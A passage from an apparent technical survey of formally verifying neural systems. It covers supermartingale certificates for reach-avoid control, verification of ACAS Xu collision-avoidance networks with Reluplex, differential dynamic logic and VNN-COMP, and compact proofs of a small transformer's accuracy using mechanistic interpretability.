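The learner changes the policy as well as the certificate. This makes the search easier, since it can adjust the policy to fit the certificate. But the guarantee then applies to the final policy, which may differ from the original in ways that the specification doesn't cover.

### The grid returns in the checker

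The verifier has to show that the expected value of V falls at uncountably many states, but can calculate it at only finitely many. It covers the states in between with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change.

For example, the corridor certificate V = 4x² has an expected change of D(x) = 0.16 − 1.44x², which must be negative for every x from 0.4 to 1. On this range, D changes by at most 2.88 per metre. The verifier divides the range into eight cells of 7.5 centimetres and calculates D at the middle of each. In the cell nearest the goal set, D is −0.116 at the middle. Every point in that cell is within 3.75 centimetres of the middle, so D is at most 0.108 higher anywhere in the cell and remains negative. D is even lower at the middle of the other seven cells, so it is negative throughout them too. Eight calculations therefore cover the whole range and, by symmetry,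 the left side of the corridor.

The verifier still divides the state space into cells, but it uses them to check the certificate rather than to build a model. It doesn't need transition probabilities between cells, so 100 cells take 100 checks instead of 10,100 intervals. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space. The verifier also has to divide the noise into cells, because it generally can't compute the expected value of a neural network exactly. Badings and colleagues take the highest value of V over each noise cell, weight it by the cell's probability, and add the results to get a sound upper bound on the expectation.

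The Lipschitz constant for the whole system combines those of the certificate, the equations of motion and the policy:

K = L_V L_f (L_π + 1)

Any looseness in one factor therefore multiplies the others, and a large K requires small cells. If a check fails, the verifier first tests whether V violates a condition at the point itself. If it does, more cells won't help, and the verifier returns the point to the learner. Otherwise, the verifier splits only the cells that failed.

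Abate's version of the loop replaces the cells with an automated solver for arithmetic constraints. Badings and colleagues write that such solvers don't scale to large networks, whereas cells are limited by the number of dimensions.

### Steep certificates and logarithms

A demanding specification makes V steep. Certifying a success probability of 99.9999% requires a β of one million, so V must climb from at most 1 to at least a million between the initial and unsafe sets. If the two sets are half a metre apart, V has to rise by about two million per metre somewhere in between.

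Badings and colleagues train the logarithm of the certificate instead. If L is the network's output, then exp(L) has to satisfy the reach-avoid conditions. L has to be at most 0 at the start and at least ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, at unsafe states. Over half a metre this requires a slope of only 28 per metre. The condition on the expected fall becomes

ln E[exp(L(x′))] ≤ L(x) − ε.

This is harder to satisfy than a fall in the average of L, because exponentials give extra weight to the highest outcomes, but in practice the smaller range of values matters more. For a threshold of 99.99%, Badings and colleagues give an example where the logarithmic check can use cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension. The best function in the corridor table has the same form, since its logarithm is the parabola 3.7(x² − 1).

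They also improved the estimates of K. Finding the smallest valid Lipschitz constant of a network is intractable, so earlier methods multiply separate limits for each layer. This overstates the constant when a neuron with large inputs has little influence on the output. Badings and colleagues weight each neuron by its influence and combine this with an existing technique for the functions between layers. For a small example network, the usual method gives a constant of 10, the weights reduce it to 6, and the combination reduces it to 4. The calculation took 0.2 seconds for their full networks. A competing program took 0.5 seconds to produce its first answer, which was 40% larger on average, and usually took more than 100 seconds to find a smaller constant than theirs.

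### Experiments in two to four dimensions

Badings and colleagues compared the new checks with their own implementation of the earlier method. Both used a certificate and a policy with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. They ran every task ten times and recorded a failure if three or more runs took over 30 minutes. The table gives the highest probability that each method certified and the average time:

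| Task | Dimensions | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% (721 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% (252 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 90% or above | 99.9999% (454 s) |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% (400 s) |

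On the pendulum, using logarithms alone certified 99.9999% in 218 seconds, while using better Lipschitz constants alone reached only 90%. On the planar robot, only using both together certified anything, and even that failed at 99.9999%. In a preliminary four-dimensional test, the method certified 99.99% within 90 minutes in five of ten runs.

Developers relying on testing alone would need about three million trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of failure is at most one in a million. Computing the certificate takes a few minutes, but its bound depends on the equations and the noise distribution being right.

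The loop also worked with policies from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, though no training settings were reliable on every task. Policies trained for longer tended to take slightly more time to verify. Badings and colleagues suggest that training only for reward can overfit the policy to that reward.

### Building the check into the training

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, combine the learner and the verifier. They divide the state space into cells and use an algorithm that bounds a network's output over a whole cell. The training loss adds up the worst possible violations in all the cells. If the loss reaches zero, no state violates any condition, and the trained network is a valid certificate. They also prove a partial converse. If a network satisfies all the conditions by a margin, its loss goes to zero as the cells shrink, provided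 the bounds on its output become exact.

Their systems move in continuous time, where the certificate has to fall at every instant. In one dimension, with average speed f and noise strength g, the expected rate of change of V is

f(x)V′(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x).

This must be negative outside the goal and unsafe sets, and the guarantee is again 1 − 1/β. Because the condition uses the second derivative V″, V can't be a network built from the ReLU function, whose output has sharp corners.

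Kong and colleagues limit the number of cells by splitting only those with the worst violations and regularly merging neighbouring ones. The method can also train a controller together with its certificate. It was practical up to about five dimensions.

A variant for larger systems trains on random samples instead of cells. It fixes most of the network and adjusts only the last layer, which turns the search into a linear optimisation problem that can handle very many samples. This works in at least ten dimensions, but the guarantee is weaker. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a region that random samples would rarely hit. More samples make this region smaller, but the method doesn't show where it is or what happens inside it.

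The bound 1 − 1/β requires the conditions to hold at every relevant state, so it doesn't follow from the sampling result alone. Every run might pass through the uncovered region, for instance if that region lies in a narrow doorway between the robot and its charger. The ten-dimensional result is therefore much weaker than the five-dimensional one, even though Kong and colleagues call the network a certificate in both cases.

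### When the model has unknown parameters

All of these proofs assume that the equations and noise are known. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) allows some of the numbers in the model to be unknown within given limits. It adds each unknown number to the state as an extra coordinate that never changes, so a certificate for the enlarged system covers every permitted value, and its strategy can depend on the value.

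For example, suppose we know only that the standard deviation σ of the shifts in the corridor is at most 0.2 and that the controller multiplies the deviation by some factor r between 0 and 1. The expected rise of x² is σ² − (1 − r²)x², which is still at most 0.04, so the 40% bound holds for all these robots. That bound is loose because it ignores the steering, which is also why it holds despite errors in the model of the steering. The 15% bound depends on the factor 0.8 and would need a new calculation.

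This treatment suits the slippery floor, where measurements gave only a range for the probability of a slip, but every unknown number adds a dimension to the search. Mallik and Žikelić used polynomial models and tested their programs on random walks along a continuous line.

### Does a true property always have a certificate?

A search can fail because no certificate of the chosen kind exists, but a complete proof rule guarantees that one exists for every system that has the property. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) cites a standard result that the simplest safety rule is complete on general state spaces, including uncountable ones. The rule requires a function V that is at least 1 at unsafe states and never rises on average at safe ones. The exact probability of ever reaching an unsafe state meets both conditions, so it is a certificate, and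 it gives the best possible bound. Knowing that this certificate exists doesn't make it easy to find, because calculating that probability was the original problem.

Longer-term requirements are harder to certify. For example, the household robot should recharge whenever its battery runs low, for as long as it operates. In an idealised endless run, this means that if the low-battery alarm goes off infinitely often, the robot also docks infinitely often. Finite combinations of such statements can express all ω-regular properties. This large class includes everything expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard specification language.

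A Streett supermartingale, an existing type of certificate, assigns each state a nonnegative number. On average, this number must fall by a fixed amount at each alarm and must not rise at other states away from the dock. It may rise freely at the dock. Since the number can't become negative, infinitely many alarms require infinitely many visits to the dock. This rule is sound but incomplete.

Abate and Ichtchenko give the example of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. The casino lends to anyone who falls into debt, but debtors play with a coin that favours the casino. With probability 1, the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. A Streett supermartingale for this property would have to fall by a fixed amount at every step without debt, so the expected number of such steps would have to be finite. But in a fair game the expected time before the gambler first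 goes into debt is infinite, so the property has no certificate of this type even though it is true.

Abate and Ichtchenko divide the proof into parts. A gambler who owes $1, and wins each bet with probability 45% while in debt, gets out of debt with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Each time the gambler goes into debt, there is therefore at least an 18% chance that the debt is permanent, so the probability of escaping again and again shrinks to zero. A separate certificate must prove that a gambler without debt always falls into debt eventually. For properties that hold with a probability below 1, the proof also needs a region that the system is likely never to leave.

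They prove that this division into parts is complete on general state spaces. For a property that holds with probability 1, suitable regions always exist. For other properties, regions can be chosen that bring the bound as close as desired to the true probability. But part of the proof is showing that the system reaches a region with probability 1, and the two certificate rules they use for this are known to be complete only for countable state spaces. That covers the gambler's wealth in whole dollars but not a robot's position, where the full rules are still sound but a true property might lack a certificate.

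*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2025) had already introduced a complete type of certificate for ω-regular properties that hold with probability 1. It assigns each state a probability distribution instead of a number. Abate and Ichtchenko object that these certificates are hard to construct automatically, because existing methods search for numerical functions. But Kura and Unno provide a search algorithm for the next most powerful type in their hierarchy.

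### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already produces a function of the state. The value function gives the expected future reward under a policy, with rewards t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show that it can serve as a certificate if the reward suits the specification. For the battery property, the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step at the dock, or in any state from which neither an alarm nor a visit to the dock will ever happen again. If V is the value function for this reward, then

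W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(x)

is a Streett supermartingale. As the robot gets closer to the dock, its expected future reward rises and W falls.

The theorem covers finite, countable and continuous state spaces, but it assumes that the policy satisfies the property with probability 1, so it doesn't apply to a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time. It also assumes that the expected time from an alarm to the next reward has an upper limit H that applies everywhere. The reward described above requires knowing which states the robot can never leave under its policy, but a second reward design in the same work needs only the specification.

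By the theorem, a good policy has such a certificate, but proving that a particular policy is good still requires calculating W and checking it at every state. The margin for error can be tiny, because the guaranteed fall in W at an alarm is only (1 − γ)γ^(H−1). With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000 steps, this is about 0.0000004, while W itself can be as large as 100. A neural network that approximates the value function would normally have much larger errors, which could hide the fall. Abate, Contro and colleagues tested the idea only on finite grid worlds, where they could calculate the value function by solving a system of equations.

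## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks

A neural certificate is only as reliable as the program that bounds its output over a whole region of states. Researchers have developed many of these programs using a set of networks that compute how an aircraft should turn when another comes close. The networks are a convenient test case because they are small, their inputs are physical quantities, and their correct behavior is fairly clear.

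The collision-avoidance networks come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. The original design stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 neural networks that can replace the table and take up less than 3 MB.

Each network receives five real numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation take only a few fixed values, and each of the 45 combinations has its own network. The network scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

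Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The system takes five real-valued inputs, so those encounters leave uncountably many situations untested.

### Bounding the output of a network

An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in six layers. Each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get z, then outputs relu(z) = max(0, z). A verifier has to bound the network's output scores over a box of inputs, for example every combination of distance and speed within given ranges.

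The simplest method is interval propagation. It starts with a range for each input and works out a range for each neuron, layer by layer. The final range is sound but often not tight. Take the function

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x)

for x between 0 and 1. Its value is always 0. Interval propagation gives each term the range [0, 1], so the difference could be anything from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, and the result is [−1, 1]. The calculation ignores the fact that both terms are the same number.

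Cutting the input range into ten equal pieces tightens the bounds. On the piece from 0.3 to 0.4, each term lies between 0.3 and 0.4, so the difference lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The other nine pieces give the same result. This proves that f(x) is less than 0.2, but no number of pieces can prove that f(x) is at most 0, even though that is true. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so cutting each into ten pieces would produce 100,000 boxes.

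Linear relaxation keeps more information. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs instead of by two numbers. Between 0 and 1, relu(x) equals x, so the difference is x − x = 0, which is exact. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) has a corner at zero, and no single line matches it. The line (x + 1)/2 lies above it, and the line λx lies below it for any λ from 0 to 1. An upper bound on f is therefore

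(x + 1)/2 − λx.

With λ = 0, this reaches 1 at x = 1, which is no better than interval propagation. Raising the slope λ to ½ makes it equal ½ everywhere and halves the bound, so modern verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by considering cases. Both terms are 0 when x is at most 0, and both are x when x is at least 0, so the difference is 0 in each case and one split at x = 0 gives the exact answer. In a larger network, the verifier bounds the output in each case, discards the cases where the bound proves the property, and splits the others again. Once a case fixes whether each neuron is on or off, the network is a linear function there, and a standard solver can determine exactly whether the property holds. With exact arithmetic, the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

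### What Reluplex proved and refuted

There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations of 300 neurons. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids checking nearly all of them. It searches for a counterexample with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, and temporarily allows some neurons' outputs not to match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches one by one. If five repairs fail to settle a neuron, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. After splitting on about 10% of the neurons, it could often deduce the states of the rest. If no case contains a counterexample, the property holds for every input in the region.

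Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the 45 networks and some on only one. These seven show the range:

| Property | Networks | Result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 2.7 hours per proof |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 39 minutes per refutation |
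| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | all proved | 11 and 5 minutes |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |

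Across all ten properties, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, refuted 36 and timed out on five. One of the proofs took 50 hours. The property in the first row needed about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰.

The refutations had two causes. In the last row, the network's output differed from the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations in the second row showed acceptable behaviour. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn after the intruder is far away. The specification for that row was too strict, which nobody had noticed until a verifier produced counterexamples.

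Katz and colleagues also gave five general-purpose solvers eight simpler questions, with up to four hours for each. The best of these solvers answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. But Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers for speed, so Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee its soundness.

### Hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle of the kind called 3-SAT, one looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

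y = 1 − relu(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. A network can add up these values for n clauses, and its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A few extra neurons force the real-valued inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output reaches n could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle. Nobody knows a method that does this for all puzzles in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

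So any exact verifier will probably take exponentially long on some networks. Anyone can check a counterexample to a property by running the network on it once, but a property that holds may have no proof that is comparably easy to check. If NP and coNP differ, as is widely believed, some true properties of networks have no short certificate of any kind. A proof can therefore be too long to check, which qualifies the hope of Dalrymple and colleagues that proofs are hard to find but easy to check.

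The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't predict how hard a particular network will be to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 100 networks built from random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables. Three verifiers solved all 100 networks. The problem is also decidable, unlike verifying programs in general, so an exact verifier always finishes eventually.

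### From one output to a whole encounter

Every property in the table concerns one output at one moment, but safety requires the aircraft to stay apart for the whole encounter. Suppose an intruder is directly ahead and a network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right". It never issues "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the property in the third row, but the aircraft keeps flying almost straight ahead. Engineers call a property of the network alone open-loop, and a property of the network together with the moving aircraft closed-loop. Sasaki (2026), in a report on a yearly competition for closed-loop problems, notes that VNN-COMP focuses on open-loop specifications. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advisories prevents collisions.

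Closed-loop verifiers usually follow the set of possible states forward in time, enclosing it in a slightly larger set at each step. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that such guarantees hold only for a limited time, typically seconds rather than minutes or hours. They also find shortcomings in earlier closed-loop work on the ACAS networks. One analysis simplified the networks' outputs. Another relied on hand-derived approximations and found unsafe points without identifying all of them. A third rounded continuous values, so its result strictly applied only to the rounded system. That result would carry over to the original system if the aircraft's software did the same rounding, as with the networks trained on grid cells.

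### A symbolic proof for unlimited time

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer first prove symbolically which actions are safe, then use a network verifier to check that the network always chooses one of them. They illustrate the idea with a car approaching another that is driving ahead of it at constant speed.

Let p be the gap between the cars, v the speed at which the gap is closing, and B the strongest braking. Under full braking, p falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate B. The quantity 2Bp − v² therefore changes at the rate

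−2Bv + 2vB = 0.

If it is at least zero when the car starts braking, it remains so, and p can't become negative. In other words, the car can still avoid a crash as long as

p ≥ v²/(2B).

The right-hand side is the braking distance. A controller that acts every T seconds may always brake fully. It may also keep its speed until it next acts if p is at least v²/(2B) + vT, because the condition will still hold at that point. With B = 5 m/s², v = 10 m/s and T = 0.1 s, the braking distance is 10 metres, and the car may keep its speed if the gap is at least 11 metres. By the same induction as for the backup controller in Dalrymple's thesis, the condition holds forever. The proof covers all real values of p and v without a grid.

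Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal language for arguments like this one. Its formulas can state that a property holds after every possible run of a program that contains both control decisions and differential equations. The proof rules don't require solving the equations, as the calculation with 2Bp − v² shows. A proof usually reduces the problem to statements about polynomials over the real numbers, and an algorithm can decide any such statement. The algorithm's running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so it is practical for a problem with only a gap and a speed, but not for one that includes every neuron of a network.

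The network therefore needs a separate check, in which the verifier looks for a state that satisfies the condition on p and v but where the network outputs a forbidden action. Teuber and colleagues prove that if no such state exists, the safety guarantee applies to the network for unlimited time. The verifier doesn't have to follow the car's motion because the symbolic proof already covers it.

Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't handle v² directly. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight pieces and divide the inputs into regions that don't overlap, so that the verifier analyses each region only once. For the aircraft networks, their method produced 19,000 separate questions, whereas an existing rewriting method could have produced up to 39 trillion.

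Approximating the curved condition with straight pieces can cause false alarms. To rule these out, an exact solver can check the original condition in a region around each suspected counterexample where the network is linear, using only the network's few inputs as variables. This check makes the method complete as well as sound for piecewise-linear networks.

This approach shows that finite abstraction isn't always necessary, although it is common and Dalrymple described it to his commenter as part of verifying real systems. The approach analyzes the physical motion without grouping it into cells. The network check divides the inputs into finitely many regions, but the final answer is exact within each one, so the division adds computing time without reducing precision. Someone must first find the right condition on p and v. Teuber and colleagues take such conditions from existing work in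 control theory, which is an option only where that work exists.

### Two safe cases and six unsafe ones

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks for a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend instead of turning. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, which authorities define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It has one network for each previous advisory, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons each. Platzer and other researchers had already proved in dL which vertical advisories are safe.

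The check covered intruders in level flight at a relative height of up to 8,000 feet, with 6 to 40 seconds until the near collision:

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | First counterexample (minutes) | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | | |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | | |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 2 | 49,428 |
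| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 5 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 58 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 22 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 83 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 32 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network advises a descent instead. Six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide, although a better advisory would have kept them apart. In the six unsafe cases, the program lists every region that contains such an error. Developers could use that list to retrain the network or to decide when a backup controller should take over. The number of regions doesn't show how large they are or how often aircraft would enter them.

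The "safe" results cover only encounters that start where, according to the symbolic proof, a collision is avoidable. They don't cover the advisory "clear of conflict", so they don't rule out a collision caused by the network's failure to give an alert. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for the two safe networks as well. The "do not climb" result also depended on the exact final check, because the approximation alone had flagged violations that weren't real.

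In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well in trials, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. Analysing the network for the car example took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network's size and the approximation.

### What network verifiers can do now

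The 2025 competition included the ACAS Xu networks again, as 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three programs solved all of them, finding that the property being checked holds in 139 and fails in 47. Their results include the property about strong turns on which Reluplex had timed out. A fourth program, which only samples inputs, found 43 of the 47 violations.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best programs now resemble each other. They compute linear bounds on graphics processors and combine them with branch-and-bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the competition's main track, including every problem in at least ten of its 16 sets. These six sets differ widely in difficulty:

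| Problem set | What the program has to decide | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Does the network obey the rules for advisories? | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| cersyve | Does a safety certificate meet its conditions in every state? | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 100% |
| safeNLP | Do all variations of a sentence get the right label? | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| MetaRoom | Does the label survive a tiny camera movement? | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99% |
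| CORA | Does every image in a given set get the right label? | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | Does the label survive small changes to an image? | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |

A problem counts as solved whether the program proves the property or refutes it. In the CORA set, α,β-CROWN proved 22 properties and refuted 131. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 set and removed the images that a simple method could verify, which lowered the figure for that set. Another program reported 95% of the CIFAR-100 properties as proved, but at least 19 of those results contradict counterexamples that α,β-CROWN reported.

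The cersyve problems are the most closely related to the previous section. Each one combines a certificate, a controller and the equations of motion into a single network, and the verifier must determine whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout a bounded state space. α,β-CROWN proved six certificates valid and refuted the other six. The next best program solved only ten of the 12, so even networks with a few thousand parameters can be difficult to verify when the property has to hold everywhere in that space.

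The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in the language models that Hatfield-Dodds had in mind. This network was in a separate track for problems that fewer teams had chosen. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next competition for July 2026, so the 2025 figures may already understate what the programs can do.

### From robustness to goals

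The large networks in the competition mostly face questions about local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate.

Katz and colleagues found an input to one of the ACAS Xu networks where changes of up to 0.05 could alter the advisory, and proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not. They could prove robustness at all inputs at once only for small networks.

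The regions in these proofs are tiny. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. In one set of image problems, each of 3,072 colour values can change by up to 1/255 of its range, so the proof for one image covers less than one part in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ of all possible images. Most possible images are noise, but the region also excludes practically every other photograph.

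Local robustness also doesn't require the label to be right. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin might have been perfectly robust, meaning that small changes to the pixels would never have altered its moves. Moving the coin to another part of the level changes some pixels completely, so the new image is far outside the region that local robustness covers.

The ACAS Xu properties are closer to claims about goals because they specify what the network should do throughout a large region. Engineers can write these properties because "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" is a condition on five numbers, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for all the images that contain a coin.

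The safeNLP set contains similar problems for language. Each is to prove that a small network recognises every variation of a sentence, such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof must then cover every point in a box around the variations that the researchers generated. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647 of the 1,080 boxes, even though the developers had trained the networks to resist them. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box.

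The closed-loop proofs of Teuber and colleagues come closest to verifying goal alignment, since avoiding collisions is part of the system's purpose. These proofs were easier than a proof about CoinRun or a household robot would be, because failure is defined physically, the equations of motion are simple, and earlier work had already established which actions are safe. They cover only the "avoid" half of a reach-avoid property.

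## A small transformer proved correct at different costs

The programs that verified the aircraft networks use a network's weights without an explanation of what those weights do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to provide one by reverse-engineering the algorithm that a trained network uses. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation reduces the computation a proof requires. They ran many different proofs on the same networks and compared the computation each proof required with the tightness of its bound.

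The networks are tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each one receives a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. Each network has a single layer with no ReLU neurons and about 8,000 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the sequences. On average, the trained networks were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

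The theorem for each network has the form

share of all sequences that the network gets right ≥ b.

A proof consists of a mathematical argument and a computation. The argument shows that a program never returns a number above the network's true accuracy, whatever the network's weights are. The computation runs that program on one network and returns b. The computation makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so the researchers measure length by counting arithmetic operations.

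### How the network finds the largest number

The network gives each of the four numbers an attention score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each number also contributes to 64 output scores, one for each possible answer. The network averages these contributions using the weights, adds a small direct effect of the last number in the sequence, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

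In the trained networks, the attention score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1. The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so each number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. In the sequence 12, 40, 55, 23, nearly all the weight goes to 55. Each number mainly raises the output score for itself, so the network answers 55. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

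### From 140 trillion operations to 2 million

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion, and its bound is exact.

A faster proof uses the fact that the network averages the contributions. In the sequence 12, 40, 55, 23, either 12 or 40 does more to push the network towards a given wrong answer. Replacing the one that does less with a copy of the other makes the sequence harder. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network gets a few such simplified sequences right, it also gets the original right. The program therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are about 87,000 of these, and for each one the program assumes the least favourable order. The proof is called cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. It needs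 about 2²⁵ operations, 4 million times fewer than brute force, and certifies an accuracy of 95.3%.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid listing the combinations of three numbers. If the third number is well below the largest, it gets so little weight that its exact value hardly matters, so the program can assume the most harmful small number every time. If the third number is too close to the largest, the program counts the sequence as a failure. In the network the researchers studied most closely, about 6.9% of sequences were counted as failures for this reason. The standard version of the proof takes about 2²¹ operations and certifies 70.2% of sequences.

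Without one trick, the certified accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. Suppose the largest number adds between 0 and 10 to one part of a score and subtracts the same amount from another part. The total effect is always 0, but a program that finds the worst case of each part separately gets −10. The same error occurs in interval propagation with relu(x) − relu(x). The trick is to move the average of one part into the other before finding the worst cases, so that most of the effect cancels.

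In total, there are 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic one. These rows, averaged over the 151 networks, show the range:

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
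| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct effect | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The simplified versions save little computation here because every sub-cubic proof still requires calculating the copying part in full. Their advantage would appear with more than 64 possible values. The figures show only what these researchers achieved, not lower limits on the computation a proof needs, which a later section covers.

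### Why understanding shortens a proof

A brute-force proof treats the network as an unexplained table with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ entries. Knowing that the network works through attention scores and copying, researchers can describe it with a few 64-by-64 tables. By this measure, the cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ numbers unexplained, and the sub-cubic proofs leave 2¹² to 2¹³.

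The attention scores have an even simpler structure. Their table has one row for each possible last number and one column for each number the network can attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so the table is close to rank one, meaning that each entry is approximately a row value times a column value. This approximation needs 128 numbers instead of 4,096, but the proof still has to account for how far it is from the real table. Among proofs that use the approximation, the bound tends to be tighter for networks whose tables are closer to rank one, although the correlation is moderate.

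A better explanation therefore gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. Across all the strategies, however, proofs that use more of the explanation have looser bounds, because they also simplify more and none of the simplifications is exact.

### Small errors that multiply

The attention table is the product of four matrices. To avoid the cost of multiplying them out, Gross and colleagues split each matrix into a simple main part and a small leftover. The main parts are cheap to multiply. The program then needs a bound on the product of the four leftovers, and specifically on how much it can change the difference between two attention scores. For the network that they studied most closely, the results were:

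| Method | Bound on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the leftovers out and look (the true value) | 1.85 |
| Multiply them out, then use the product's largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four leftovers | 43 |
| Follow the largest differences through the four matrices | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four leftovers | 2,732 |

In these units, the attention score rises by about 7 each time the number increases by 1. A change of 1.85 is too small to reverse the order of two neighbouring numbers. With a bound of 43, the program can't rule out that the network attends more to 49 than to 55. The bound of 2,732 is about six times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63.

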